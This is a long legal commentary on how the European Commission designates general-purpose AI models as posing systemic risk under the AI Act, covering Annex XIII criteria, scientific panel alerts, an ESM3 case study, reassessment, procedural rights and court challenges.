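The Commission can designate a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk even if its provider has not notified the Commission. The Act grants this power in two provisions, which the Commission treats as separate routes in its Guidelines. Article 52(4) covers models that the Commission judges equivalent to the most capable ones, using the criteria in Annex XIII. The last sentence of Article 52(1) covers models whose providers should have notified the Commission but did not.

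### When the duties begin

A decision under Article 52(4) creates the classification. The provider owes the Article 55 duties only from when the Commission informs it of the decision, so its earlier conduct cannot breach them. Under Article 52(1), the Commission instead confirms a classification that began when the model acquired high-impact capabilities, and the duties run from that date.

The date on which a company's Article 55 duties begin determines which conduct the Commission can fine. Suppose a company's training run passes 10^25 FLOP on 1 October 2026, the company tells nobody, and the Commission finds out and designates the model on 1 September 2027. By then the company has had the Article 55 duties for eleven months. The Commission can fine it for failing to notify and for neglecting those duties, provided it acted intentionally or negligently. Now suppose instead that the run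 stopped at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and produced an unremarkable model, which the Commission designated on the same day because millions of people had started using it. The Commission cannot fine that company under Article 55 for the preceding eleven months, because its duties began only with the designation.

A designated AI provider also gets no time to prepare, because under the Guidelines its duties begin on the day it learns of the decision. The Digital Markets Act, by contrast, gives a newly designated gatekeeper six months to comply. A company that has never assessed systemic risk could hardly produce a full set of evaluations immediately.

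Article 52(1) is worded more broadly than the Guidelines suggest. In the European Commission's online text, the sentence covers any model "presenting systemic risks of which it has not been notified", whether or not the provider broke a rule by not notifying the Commission. The Guidelines mention only providers that were in breach. The narrower reading is fairer because it limits backdated duties to companies that were required to notify and ignored the requirement.

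A company that did not notify the Commission has missed its chance to send a rebuttal, which Article 52(2) ties to the notification. It can presumably still argue that its model presents no systemic risk, because Article 52(1) allows the Commission to designate only models that present such a risk.

### The criteria in Annex XIII

Annex XIII lists seven criteria that the Commission must take into account (the full text is on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website run by the non-profit Future of Life Institute). Anyone can check the facts relevant to some of these criteria, but others depend on records that only the provider holds.

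| Criterion | What outsiders can find out | What needs the provider's data |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | The exact number, if the weights are downloadable | The number for a closed model |
| (b) Quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens | Whatever the provider's public training summary reveals | Token counts, sources and filtering |
| (c) Training computation in FLOP, or as indicated by estimated cost, time or energy use | Rough estimates from chips, time or spending | Training logs |
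| (d) Input and output types, the state-of-the-art thresholds for each, and specific types such as biological sequences | Nearly everything, from using the model | Abilities the provider has not released |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including tasks done without extra training, adaptability, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Test results for the released version | Results without filters or refusals |
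| (f) High impact on the internal market through reach, presumed at 10,000 registered business users established in the Union | Customer numbers the provider has announced | The customer register |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | User numbers the provider has announced | Account records |

The annex does not rank the criteria. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment", so the Commission may give a model's test results more weight than its size. But it cannot designate a model for reasons outside the annex, and none of the seven criteria concerns harm a model has already done. A serious incident could draw the Commission's attention to a model, but the Commission would still need to justify designating it under the listed criteria. The Commission can update the list by delegated act.

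Under criterion (c), if a provider does not disclose its FLOP total, the Commission can use training cost, time or energy instead. The Commission earlier estimated that training at the 10^25 threshold costs tens of millions of euros, so a credible report of a EUR 3 million run would suggest a total well below the threshold. This would be weak evidence, because a published budget may leave out synthetic data generation or the training of existing weights, and the compute for both generally counts toward the total.

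Criterion (d) allows the Commission to judge a model against others of the same kind. A video generator could qualify by matching the best video generators, even if language models can do far more. The Guidelines do not set a threshold for any type of output.

Anyone with access to a released model can run benchmarks on it to assess criterion (e). But these benchmarks test the version the provider released, and its filters or trained refusals may hide abilities that a determined user could recover. For a closed model, only the provider can readily test without those filters and refusals.

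This criterion matters most for AI agents, programs that take in information and act on it, for instance by operating other software. The European Commission states in its online FAQ that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in designating a model that underlies an agent. Because the Commission makes an overall assessment, this probably means that these factors can decide a close case. For example, if two models had the same scores on written questions, the Commission might designate only the one that can work unsupervised for hours with a browser and a command line.

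Tools often belong to the software around a model, and another company may have added them. The annex counts the tools a model "has access to" without specifying who must have provided the access. A model might therefore be classified as posing systemic risk because of what its provider's customers built, although the provider could often have foreseen this. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

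The presumption in criterion (f) establishes only reach, one of seven criteria. Reach is still important because Article 51(1)(b) allows designation for either equivalent capabilities or an equivalent "impact".

The annex does not define a registered business user or set a period for counting them. If a provider has 12,000 business accounts in the Union but only 3,000 were active last year, the wording favours the figure of 12,000, because the annex counts users to whom the provider has "made available" the model. Businesses that reach the model through a cloud company may be registered only with that company, so the provider may not know how many there are. An open model that anyone can download may have no registered users, however widely businesses use it, so neither (f) nor (g) is a good measure of its reach.

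The Commission can demand documents and information from the provider under Article 91 when outside evidence is insufficient. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Verifying the answers is harder. In November 2026, The Future Society and two other civil society groups, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify what companies report about compute and evaluation results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

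### The scientific panel's alerts

A qualified alert from the scientific panel can prompt a designation under Article 52(4). The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules and limits it to 60 members. Members serve renewable two-year terms, during which they may not work for or have a contract with an AI provider in a way that could affect their independence. They must publish their declarations of interest.

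At least four-fifths of the scientific panel's members must be nationals of the EU or of the three other countries in the European Economic Area. The European Commission's published list has 60 members, of whom 49 meet this requirement. The other eleven include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Most members work in universities, and their fields include capability evaluation, cyber offence and the measurement of compute. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

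*Article 90*, in the European Commission's online text, allows the panel to send an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The alert must include the panel's reasons, the provider's point of contact, the relevant facts and anything else the panel considers relevant.

Any panel member can start preparing an alert without a request from the Commission, but a majority of the panel, at least 31 of the 60 members, must vote to send it. A rapporteur (the member in charge of a task) needs the support of only a third of the panel, or 20 members, to request that the Commission demand the provider's data. The AI Office can refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate. The panel cannot appoint its own rapporteur, so members who draft an alert on their own initiative may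 have to rely on public evidence.

The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use the Commission's powers to request information, evaluate the model or request measures from the provider. If it decides against using any of these powers, it must close the alert. If it decides to use one, it must first inform the European AI Board, which represents the member states. A rapporteur and two contributors then advise the Commission. The process can take longer than two weeks because the AI Office can request more information and treat the alert as incomplete until that information arrives.

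The Commission must examine an alert from the scientific panel but does not have to designate the model. The implementing regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses a request for data, but does not require it to tell the panel why it closed an alert. *Recital 163*, in the European Commission's online text, describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations, but Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers.

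Article 52(4) refers only to alerts about a concrete risk, under Article 90(1)(a). It omits alerts that a model meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk, under Article 90(1)(b), although these are the more natural basis for designation. The omission should matter little in practice, because the Commission can still designate the model on its own initiative after such an alert.

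### The case for designating ESM3

ESM3, a family of protein models from EvolutionaryScale, is an example of how Annex XIII might apply to a specialised tool. A user enters part of a protein and the model fills in the rest, working with the protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and biological function. The three versions have 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, while the larger two are available only through an API with safety filtering.

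*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* first assesses the potential for harm by dividing a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. It concludes that ESM3 could make four of them easier. As the paper acknowledges, this conclusion is a judgement based on ESM3's documentation, and no experiment supports it. The paper also cites Peppin and colleagues (2025), who think that today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. It responds with a 2020 model by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson (now a member of the scientific panel), in which making several steps easier raises an attacker's chance of success even if no single step becomes trivial.

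The paper finds that two of the criteria in Annex XIII favour designating ESM3. Criterion (d) gives biological sequences as an example of a relevant type of input or output, and ESM3 was a leading model for protein design, which supports designation under criterion (e), on capabilities. The remaining criteria offer less support. ESM3's training compute is well below the threshold, and the number of registered users is a poor measure of how widely a downloadable version is used. The Commission could still decide, in an overall assessment, that ESM3's biological capabilities count for more than its size.

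The Commission can designate only general-purpose AI models, and the case for designating ESM3 is weakest here because it may not be one. The paper finds some support in the Act's recitals for treating it as one. Even the smallest ESM3 exceeds the billion parameters that Recital 98 associates with general models, and other software can easily build on it. But the Guidelines' indicative criterion requires output in language, images or video, and ESM3 generates proteins. The paper concludes that the Act does not appear to regulate ESM3 in any meaningful way at present.

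A supporter of designation could reply that a model's actual capabilities override the criterion. ESM3 can propose new protein sequences, predict structures, find sequences that fit a given structure and label a protein's function, whereas the chess program that the Commission excludes can only play chess.

However, the excluded examples include models of weather patterns and physical systems. A weather model can forecast temperature, rainfall and storms, which are also distinct tasks within one science. If variety within a single field were enough, the Commission would have to explain why it excluded weather models. The mention of biological sequences in Annex XIII does not settle the point either, because it would make sense for a language model that can also read DNA. Under the current Guidelines, the objection seems stronger than the reply.

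The paper proposes four ways forward. The Commission could read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3 now, or revise the Guidelines so that breadth within a specialised field counts. Legislators could amend the Act so that Annex XIII applied to any model, general or not. The EU could also use other laws, such as its export controls on dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). The paper's preferred option is designation combined with revised Guidelines, which the Commission could do without new legislation.

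Designation would have a limited effect on the smallest ESM3, because people who have already downloaded it would keep their copies. It could have more effect on the larger versions, because their provider still controls access. If the three sizes came from separate large pre-training runs, they would probably be separate models under the Guidelines, and the Commission would have to designate each one. Designation does not seem close. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that in late November 2026 the panel was still working out the scope of its work on biological and other weapons risks, and it mentions no alert about any model.

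### Efficient and distilled models

Nearly all important language models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP are clearly general-purpose, so they do not raise the same difficulty as ESM3. The question is whether the Commission can show that such a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities, and designate it in time.

A company might train a 70-billion-parameter model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, mostly on text generated by another company's much larger model. Criteria (a) and (c) would count against designation because the model is small. Criterion (b) could go either way, since the data set may be modest in size but high in quality. The case for designation would rest on criterion (e). The overall assessment described in recital 111 allows the Commission to give strong test results more weight than the model's size. It would make little sense for low compute alone to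 rule out designation, since this route exists for models below the threshold.

The Act is less clear about how good a model's results must be. Article 51(1)(b) requires capabilities or an impact equivalent to those in Article 51(1)(a), which means those of the most advanced models. Recital 111 refers to models "captured by the set threshold", some of which are now far behind the leaders. If the leading models score 90 on a test of software tasks, the weakest model above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP scores 40 and a distilled model scores 70, the distilled model qualifies under the recital but probably not under the article.

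The article should prevail over the recital, whose standard would also produce a strange result. The South Korean company in the earlier example could rebut the presumption because its model, trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, trailed the frontier. Under the recital's standard, the Commission could then designate a smaller model with identical scores, trained with a tenth of the compute. Under the article's standard, many distilled models would avoid designation based on capabilities, because they usually trail the models they learned from. The Commission could still designate one if it had enough users to have the required impact.

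The Commission may not need to designate a distilled model if the company that made it also trained the large model, because the two might count as the same model. If a different company trains a model on the large model's outputs, that is a new model, and designation is the only realistic way to classify it as one with systemic risk.

The bigger weakness is that, without a notification, the Commission will usually learn of such a model's abilities after release, when it and the panel can run tests. The provider of a model behind an API can still add safeguards at that point, but it may be too late to limit access to a model with downloadable weights.

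The Commission also designates models one at a time. If twenty companies distilled comparable models in a year, it would need twenty decisions, each with its own evidence. A delegated act that lowered the threshold or added a capability benchmark would cover all twenty models at once and require their providers to notify the Commission.

The Commission might try to use Article 52(1) against a model that matched the frontier while below the threshold. The Article 55 duties would then apply from the day the model reached the frontier, even though its provider had no clear duty to notify. A company that knows its model is at the frontier therefore takes a risk if it waits for a designation before assessing the model's dangers.

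## Reassessment, procedural rights and access to the courts

A designation, and the Article 55 duties that come with it, can remain in place after the facts behind it have changed, for example because the model has lost its users or better models have overtaken it. Article 52(5) lets only some providers of systemic-risk models ask the Commission for a reassessment. The others have to rely on general EU law or go to court.

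### How reassessment works

Under the European Commission's online text of Article 52, a provider may request reassessment only if the Commission designated its model under Article 52(4), based on the criteria in Annex XIII. The provider may first make this request six months after the designation decision. If the Commission reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

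A provider's request for reassessment must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. A fall in registered users from 30 million to 4 million would be such a reason. Progress by competitors should also count, because the Commission treats the level of high-impact capabilities as changing with the most advanced models. A model designated in 2026 for matching that year's best models could be far behind by 2028, even if its provider changed nothing.

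New evidence about facts that predate the designation is a harder case. Suppose a provider discovers a year after the designation that a faulty test had inflated its model's coding score. The evidence is new, but the model is no weaker than before. In a reassessment, the Commission asks whether the model can "still" be considered to present systemic risks, which suggests that something must have changed. The provider might instead have to rely on general EU law to ask the Commission to correct its decision.

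The Commission must take a request into account, but it "may" reassess, so it can also decline. It has no deadline for answering, and the provider's duties continue in the meantime. On the literal wording, only a completed reassessment starts a new six-month wait, so a provider whose request was refused for lack of detail could send a fuller one the following week.

The EU's platform laws give designated companies more scope for reassessment. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines, puts its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission must end a designation when a service has stayed below that number for a full year. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission may reconsider a designation at any time if the facts have changed substantially or the decision relied on incomplete or incorrect information.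 The second ground would cover the faulty coding test.

### Models with no express way out

Article 52(5) does not mention providers whose rebuttal the Commission rejected under Article 52(3), or providers whose model it designated under Article 52(1) because they had failed to notify. It also omits the ordinary case of a provider that notified a model above the threshold and never contested the classification. The Guidelines are limited in the same way.

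Oddly, the South Korean company whose forecast in May was too uncertain has no right to a reassessment in November, whereas a company whose smaller model the Commission designated for its popularity can request one every six months.

A possible justification is that models above the threshold enter the class by meeting a condition, whereas designation under Annex XIII depends on the Commission's overall judgement, which it can sensibly revisit. One could argue that a model automatically leaves the class once it no longer matches the most advanced models, because Article 51(1)(a) applies to a model that "has" high-impact capabilities. But the presumption above 10^25 FLOP does not expire, and Article 52(2) allows a rebuttal only with the notification. A provider that stopped complying on this untested reading would risk a fine.

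Four other routes might help such a provider:

- **A fresh notification.** The provider could notify again and attach new arguments. The difficulty is that later versions count as the same model, so nothing triggers a second notification. The Guidelines provide for renotification only after the Commission has accepted a provider's arguments. The Commission could still choose to consider a voluntary one.
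- **A higher threshold.** If a delegated act raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the presumption would no longer cover a model trained with 2 × 10^25. The provider could then ask the Commission to withdraw an earlier rejection, unless the delegated act itself settled what happens to existing models. This route depends entirely on the Commission's timing.
- **The general duty to review decisions.** The EU courts accept that substantial new facts can entitle a company to have a final decision re-examined. This is probably the best argument for a provider whose rebuttal failed. Article 52(6) gives it some support, because the Commission must keep its published list of systemic-risk models up to date, which would be difficult if models could never leave.
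- **A court action.** The provider can challenge a rejection or designation directly, but only within a short period and on the facts as they stood at the time.

The general duty is of little help to a provider that never contested its classification, because the provider has no decision to ask the Commission to review or to challenge in court. A provider with a plausible case should therefore send arguments with its notification even if it expects the Commission to reject them, since a rejection would give it a decision to challenge.

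The Commission could narrow the gap without new legislation. It could base a designation for failure to notify on Article 52(4) as well as Article 52(1), so that the reassessment clause would cover the model, or commit in the Guidelines to considering requests from any provider in the class.

### Rights before the Commission decides

Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights applies to every decision described so far. Before the Commission takes an individual measure that would harm a company, it must hear the company. It must also give the company access to its file, subject to confidentiality, and state its reasons. Under the Guidelines, a provider whose rebuttal the Commission plans to reject receives a draft decision letter and may see its file, and the final decision explains why the arguments failed. The Guidelines do not describe the same steps for designations, but the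 Charter requires a hearing there too.

Article 94 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, applies Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance of products to providers of general-purpose AI models, with the necessary adaptations. Article 18, *Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), requires a decision to state the "exact grounds" on which it rests. The authority must normally allow at least 10 working days for comments, but in urgent cases it can act first and hear the company afterwards. The Commission could argue that Article 94 does not apply to classification decisions because it sits among the Act's enforcement provisions. However, the broad wording of Article 18, which covers "any measure, decision or order", supports including them.

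| Decision | Chance to comment | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a rebuttal | On a draft decision letter | Charter, Guidelines |
| Designating a model | Before the decision, probably with at least 10 working days | Charter, Article 94 |
| Refusing to reassess, or keeping a designation after reassessment | Through the request, and on any new evidence the Commission relies on | Charter |
| Imposing a fine | On preliminary findings, with at least 21 days | Article 101, Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 |

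A hearing is of little use to a provider that cannot see the evidence. If the scientific panel's alert prompted the designation, the provider needs to know what the panel found, and the Commission would have to disclose at least the substance of anything it relied on. The Commission might have to withhold details that came from competitors, such as unpublished scores showing how capable the most advanced models are.

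Article 78 requires the Commission to respect the provider's trade secrets, including source code, to ask only for data that is strictly necessary, to protect that data against cyberattack and to delete it when it is no longer needed.

### The rules for fining proceedings

The rules for fines are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) covers model evaluations under Article 92 and fines under Article 101. It is dated 20 July and took effect on 10 August, eight days after the Commission's power to fine began. It does not govern how the Commission rejects a rebuttal, designates a model or handles a reassessment request, but the evaluations can supply evidence for those decisions.

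Article 2 allows the Commission to demand the same level of access as the provider's own employees have, including to the model's weights and source code. The Commission can require the provider to switch off logging so that the provider cannot watch the tests. It must specify the access it wants and the time limit in its decision. Under Article 3, a provider can object that an outside expert lacks independence, for instance because the expert worked under contract for a competitor in the previous 12 months.

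Article 5 allows the Commission to order urgent interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market, even before it opens fining proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage, and the Commission must make a prima facie finding, based on a first look at the evidence, that the provider has broken the Act.

Once the Commission sends its preliminary findings, the provider has at least 21 days to reply under Article 7, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission may ignore late submissions. Article 14 treats an electronic document as received on the day the Commission sends its acknowledgement, so a reply filed on the last day could be late if the Commission does not acknowledge it that day.

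The provider can access the file only after the preliminary findings. Article 8 gives it redacted copies of every document the findings mention. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the rest of the file unredacted, and they cannot share it with the provider's staff. The engineers who best understand a disputed evaluation may therefore never see the unredacted file. Neither the provider nor the outside specialists can see internal documents of the Commission and the scientific panel. Under Article 9, a company whose confidential information is in the file normally has one week to object when the Commission plans to disclose it.

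Article 10 gives the Commission five years to impose a fine, counted from the end of a continuing breach. Each request for information restarts this period, up to a maximum of ten years, and the period stops running while a court considers the Commission's decision. If a company neglected its Article 55 duties from October 2026 until 1 September 2027, the Commission would have until September 2032 to impose a fine, or until September 2037 if its requests kept restarting the period.

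Two of the general provisions, Articles 12 and 13, apply beyond fines because they refer to time limits under the AI Act as a whole. On that wording, the two weeks for notification and the six months before a reassessment request start on the working day after the event. The Commission must also consider the right to be heard whenever it sets a deadline, and a provider can request an extension before the deadline passes. A company facing designation could rely on Article 13 if the Commission gave it ten working days to answer a long draft.

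### Challenging a decision in court

Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a company can ask the General Court to annul a Commission decision addressed to it. The company has two months from notification, and the court's rules add ten days for distance. Amazon used all of this time. The Commission designated its marketplace under the DSA on 25 April 2023, and Amazon sued on 5 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

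A company that could have challenged its designation but missed the deadline generally cannot dispute the designation later if the Commission fines it for neglecting the resulting duties.

The court reviews questions of law more closely than technical assessments. It decides for itself what the law means, so it would not defer to the Commission on whether "equivalent" capabilities in Article 51(1)(b) means equal to the frontier or merely to the weakest model above the threshold. On complex technical assessments, it checks whether the facts are accurate, the evidence complete and the conclusion supported, and otherwise intervenes only for a manifest error. An argument that the Commission chose the second-best biology benchmark would probably fail, but an argument that it ran the benchmark on the wrong version of the model could succeed. Procedural errors carry more weight where the Commission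 has wide technical discretion.

The court can change the amount of a fine, but it can only annul a designation or leave it standing.

No provider appears to have brought such a case under the AI Act yet, but companies have challenged similar designations under the platform laws. The General Court dismissed all four challenges.

| Service | Law | Designated | Action brought | Judgment | Time in court |
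|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zalando | DSA | 25 April 2023 | 27 June 2023 | 3 September 2025 | 26 months |
| Amazon Store | DSA | 25 April 2023 | 5 July 2023 | 19 November 2025 | 28 months |
| Stripchat | DSA | 20 December 2023 | 29 February 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 31 months |
| TikTok | Digital Markets Act | 5 September 2023 | November 2023 | 17 July 2024 | 8 months |

TikTok's case was so much faster because its owner, ByteDance, asked for an expedited procedure, as Lawyers Week's *EGC. Digital Markets Act* (2024) reports.

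The fashion retailer Zalando lost mainly because it lacked data. It sells its own goods beside those of outside sellers, and only the outside sellers' part counts as an online platform. Zalando used outside sellers' share of sales to estimate that part's audience at about 30 million a month. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-348/23* (2025) reports that Zalando could not show which of its more than 83 million users had actually seen outside sellers' products, so the Commission was entitled to count them all. An AI provider could have the same problem with compute if its logs cannot be used to separate training from diagnostic tests that need not count. The Commission may well then use the higher total.

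Amazon challenged the threshold itself through a plea of illegality. A company usually cannot sue over an EU law directly, but when it challenges a decision based on that law, it can use this plea to ask the court to disregard the provision. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-367/23* (2025) held that the legislature had broad discretion and made no manifest error in considering that platforms with more than 45 million users could pose systemic risks. A challenge to the AI Act's 10^25 threshold would face the same lenient test. A provider might do better to argue that the Commission had neglected its duty under Article 51(3) to keep the threshold current, because the legislature did not make that duty optional.

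Both companies have appealed. Zalando did so on 13 November 2025, and one of its six grounds is that the court reversed the burden of proof (MLex, *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal*, 2026). Amazon appealed later (Tar, *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*, 2026). The Commission also appealed in the Amazon case, although it had won, arguing that the court should not have let Amazon use a plea of illegality against some of the DSA's provisions (MLex, *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission*, 2026). If the Court of Justice agrees, AI providers may find it harder to dispute parts of the AI Act when they challenge a designation. The Court does not appear to have decided any of these appeals by early December 2026.

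Bringing a court action does not suspend a company's duties. The company can ask for interim relief, but it must show an arguable case and a threat of serious and irreparable harm. The judge then weighs its interests against the public's. Compliance costs rarely count as irreparable because money can compensate for them, but the disclosure of secrets may count. In September 2023 Amazon won a partial suspension that spared it from publishing a detailed archive of its advertisements, but the Court of Justice overturned it in March 2024. The Court accepted that Amazon might suffer serious harm but gave priority to the DSA's objectives. An AI provider worried about handing over its weights would have a stronger claim to irreparable harm, but the judge would still weigh that harm against the public interest.

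A successful court challenge does not always bring immediate relief either. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the fees that the Commission had charged Meta and TikTok for DSA supervision, but it provisionally kept the fee decisions in force, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgments of the General Court in Case T-55/24* (2025).

### How platforms have left their class

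By 6 November 2026, the European Commission's list of services designated under the DSA had 29 entries and recorded one withdrawal, that of the pornography streaming site Stripchat. The Commission ended the designation on 27 May 2025, 17 months after making it, because the site had stayed below 45 million users for an uninterrupted year, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens proceedings against pornographic platforms*. Stripchat had asked for the change, and the stricter duties ended four months after the decision.

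Stripchat could still be pursued for its earlier conduct after it left the class. On the day the Commission withdrew the designation, it opened proceedings against the site over the protection of minors, and it issued preliminary findings in March 2026. Meanwhile, the operator, Technius, was still asking the General Court to annul the original designation. At a hearing in November 2025, it argued that newer user data showed the site should never have been designated, as Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation*. The General Court accepted that Technius still had an interest in the case, according to the headnote reproduced in InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026), but dismissed it.

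The Commission removed Facebook Marketplace from the Digital Markets Act's list of designated services in April 2025, 13 months after its owner, Meta, asked it to reconsider. Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024, partly because Meta had acted to keep businesses off it. The General Court later annulled Marketplace's original designation but upheld that of Messenger, Meta's chat service, according to the Cyprus News Agency's *ΔΕΕ*.

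Both withdrawals depended on user numbers, which a company can document and sometimes control. If the Commission designated a model for its reach, the provider could close business accounts, as Meta did, since Annex XIII also uses a figure of 10,000 business users. Neither case offers much help if the Commission designated the model for its capabilities, because the provider and the Commission would have to agree on tests and on what counts as the frontier.

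The two cases also show why a company might keep suing after its designation is withdrawn. Withdrawal ends its duties only for the future, while annulment cancels the designation from the start and so removes the basis for fines covering the months between designation and withdrawal.

### One designated model, from draft to withdrawal

In an earlier hypothetical example, a company stopped training at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the Commission designated the model on 1 September 2027 because millions of people had started using it. The other dates and figures here are also invented.

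| Date | What happens | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | The Commission sends a draft decision. It relies on 30 million registered users and 20,000 business users in the Union. | Comment until at least 15 July, see its file and ask for more time. |
| 1 September 2027 | The Commission notifies the designation. | Begin the Article 55 duties the same day. |
| 11 November 2027 | The time limit for a court action ends. | Sue for annulment. |
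| 2 March 2028 | The six-month wait is over. | Request reassessment, because registered users have fallen to 12 million. |
| 12 September 2028 | The Commission reassesses the model and keeps the designation, because 15,000 businesses still use it. | Sue over this second decision until 22 November. |
| 13 March 2029 | The next wait is over. | Request reassessment again, with 4,000 business users left. |
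| 12 June 2029 | The Commission withdraws the designation. | Stop the Article 55 duties. |
| January 2030 | The General Court rules on the first action, if it takes as long as it did for Zalando. | Appeal on points of law if it loses. |

The company owes the Article 55 duties for just over 21 months. It cannot wait for the outcome of reassessment before deciding whether to sue, because the deadline for challenging the designation passes almost four months before it can first request reassessment. A judgment in January 2030 would come too late to relieve it of any duty but could still protect it from a fine. An expedited case as quick as ByteDance's would produce a ruling in July 2028, before the Commission finishes its first reassessment.

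The AI Act does not state when the duties end after a withdrawal. The table assumes that they end when the Commission informs the company, as they do under the Commission's rule for accepted rebuttals. Article 52 has no equivalent of the DSA's four-month delay.

Suppose instead that the model had passed 10^25 FLOP, the company had never notified the Commission, and the Commission had therefore designated the model under Article 52(1). The company could still sue until 11 November 2027, but it would have no right to request reassessment in March 2028, even if competing models had by then become far more capable.

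## 2 August 2025: models already released or in training

Chapter V began to apply on 2 August 2025 under Article 113. By then, companies had been selling large language models in the EU for years, and several were training new ones. A single sentence, Article 111(3), gives providers of the models already on the market until 2 August 2027 to comply. The law firm Clifford Chance calls this the "GPAI legacy clause" in *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025). The sentence remains in the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

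The Act gave no extra time for models that a company had trained but not released, or was still training, on 2 August 2025. The Commission explained in the Guidelines what providers of these models had to do.

### The first two weeks

Providers normally have two weeks to notify, but a model that passed 10^25 FLOP in May 2025 did so before anyone had a duty to notify. The European Commission therefore started the two-week period on 2 August 2025. Any provider that on that day had trained, was training or was planning to train a systemic-risk model for later release had to notify without delay, and by 16 August at the latest. Because 16 August was a Saturday, the EU's general rule on time limits moved the deadline to Monday 18 August, the next working day.

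| The model on 2 August 2025 | Notification, if above the threshold | Other duties |
|---|---|---|
| Already on the EU market | By 2 August 2027 | By 2 August 2027 |
| Trained, in training or planned, for release later | By 18 August 2025 | Article 55 duties once the model meets the condition, but not before 2 August 2025; documentation, copyright policy and training summary at release |
| Not yet planned | Within two weeks of the provider knowing that the model will cross the threshold | Same as the row above |

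"Planning" is the hardest of these words to apply. A company with a vague intention to train a large model in 2026 was planning one in the ordinary sense, but had no compute estimate to send. The ordinary test is whether the provider can reasonably foresee crossing the threshold, and it makes sense to apply it here too. Under that test, a company that had reserved the chips by 2 August should have notified that month, while one that had only discussed the idea could wait until it had a real estimate.

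The two weeks also let a company release a model before notifying the Commission. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025). If GPT-5 was a new model above the threshold, its notification deadline fell eleven days after release. This could happen only when the rules first applied, because the Commission normally expects notification around the beginning of training.

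### A year of duties without fines

From 2 August 2025, the Commission could use Article 52 to accept or reject a provider's rebuttal or to designate a model, but it could not yet demand documents or order an evaluation. The scientific panel had no members until June 2026. A designation in that first year would therefore have relied on public evidence and information the provider chose to send.

Fines became possible on 2 August 2026, and Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the Digital Omnibus did not change this date. The Commission says it will fine providers that are "not fully compliant on that date". On that wording, a company that should have notified in August 2025 but did so in December is unlikely to be fined for the delay, whereas one that had still not notified by August 2026 can be fined.

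It is less clear whether a breach during the first year can increase a fine. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider how long an infringement lasted, and the duties applied throughout that year. A company would argue that Article 101 itself did not apply until August 2026, and that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one in force at the time of the offence. The company's argument seems stronger for the months before then, though the Commission could still treat a prolonged failure to notify as evidence that the breach was deliberate. The law firm Steptoe expects the AI Office to consider whether a company made its best efforts to comply by the original deadline.

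The Commission asked providers that expected difficulties to tell the AI Office how and when they would comply. It said that during the first year it would assume signatories of the Code of Practice were acting in good faith even if they did not carry out every commitment immediately. It also plans to take into account that outside evaluators are still developing their methods and may not be consistent with each other.

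The Commission also promised "particular consideration" for providers that had not placed a systemic-risk model on the market before 2 August 2025, above all so that they can release on time. This helps a start-up whose first model above 10^25 FLOP came out in autumn 2025, as well as an established company whose earlier models were all small. The promise does not extend any deadline. A start-up that missed the notification date was still in breach, but could cite the promise when the Commission decided how to respond.

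### Which models count as old

Companies usually update a model within two years, so the 2027 date helps them only if it still applies after an update. Whether it does depends on the Commission's lifecycle rule. The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning at the start of the large pre-training run, the foundational run on a large amount of data, even if smaller experimental runs came before it. Anything the provider does to the model after that point, or pays someone else to do, is part of the same model's lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release.

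The Commission chose this broad reading because developers often distil, merge and quantise models (quantising means storing parameters less precisely so that the model costs less to run), which makes it hard to distinguish one model from the next. The provider's version numbers and product names do not matter.

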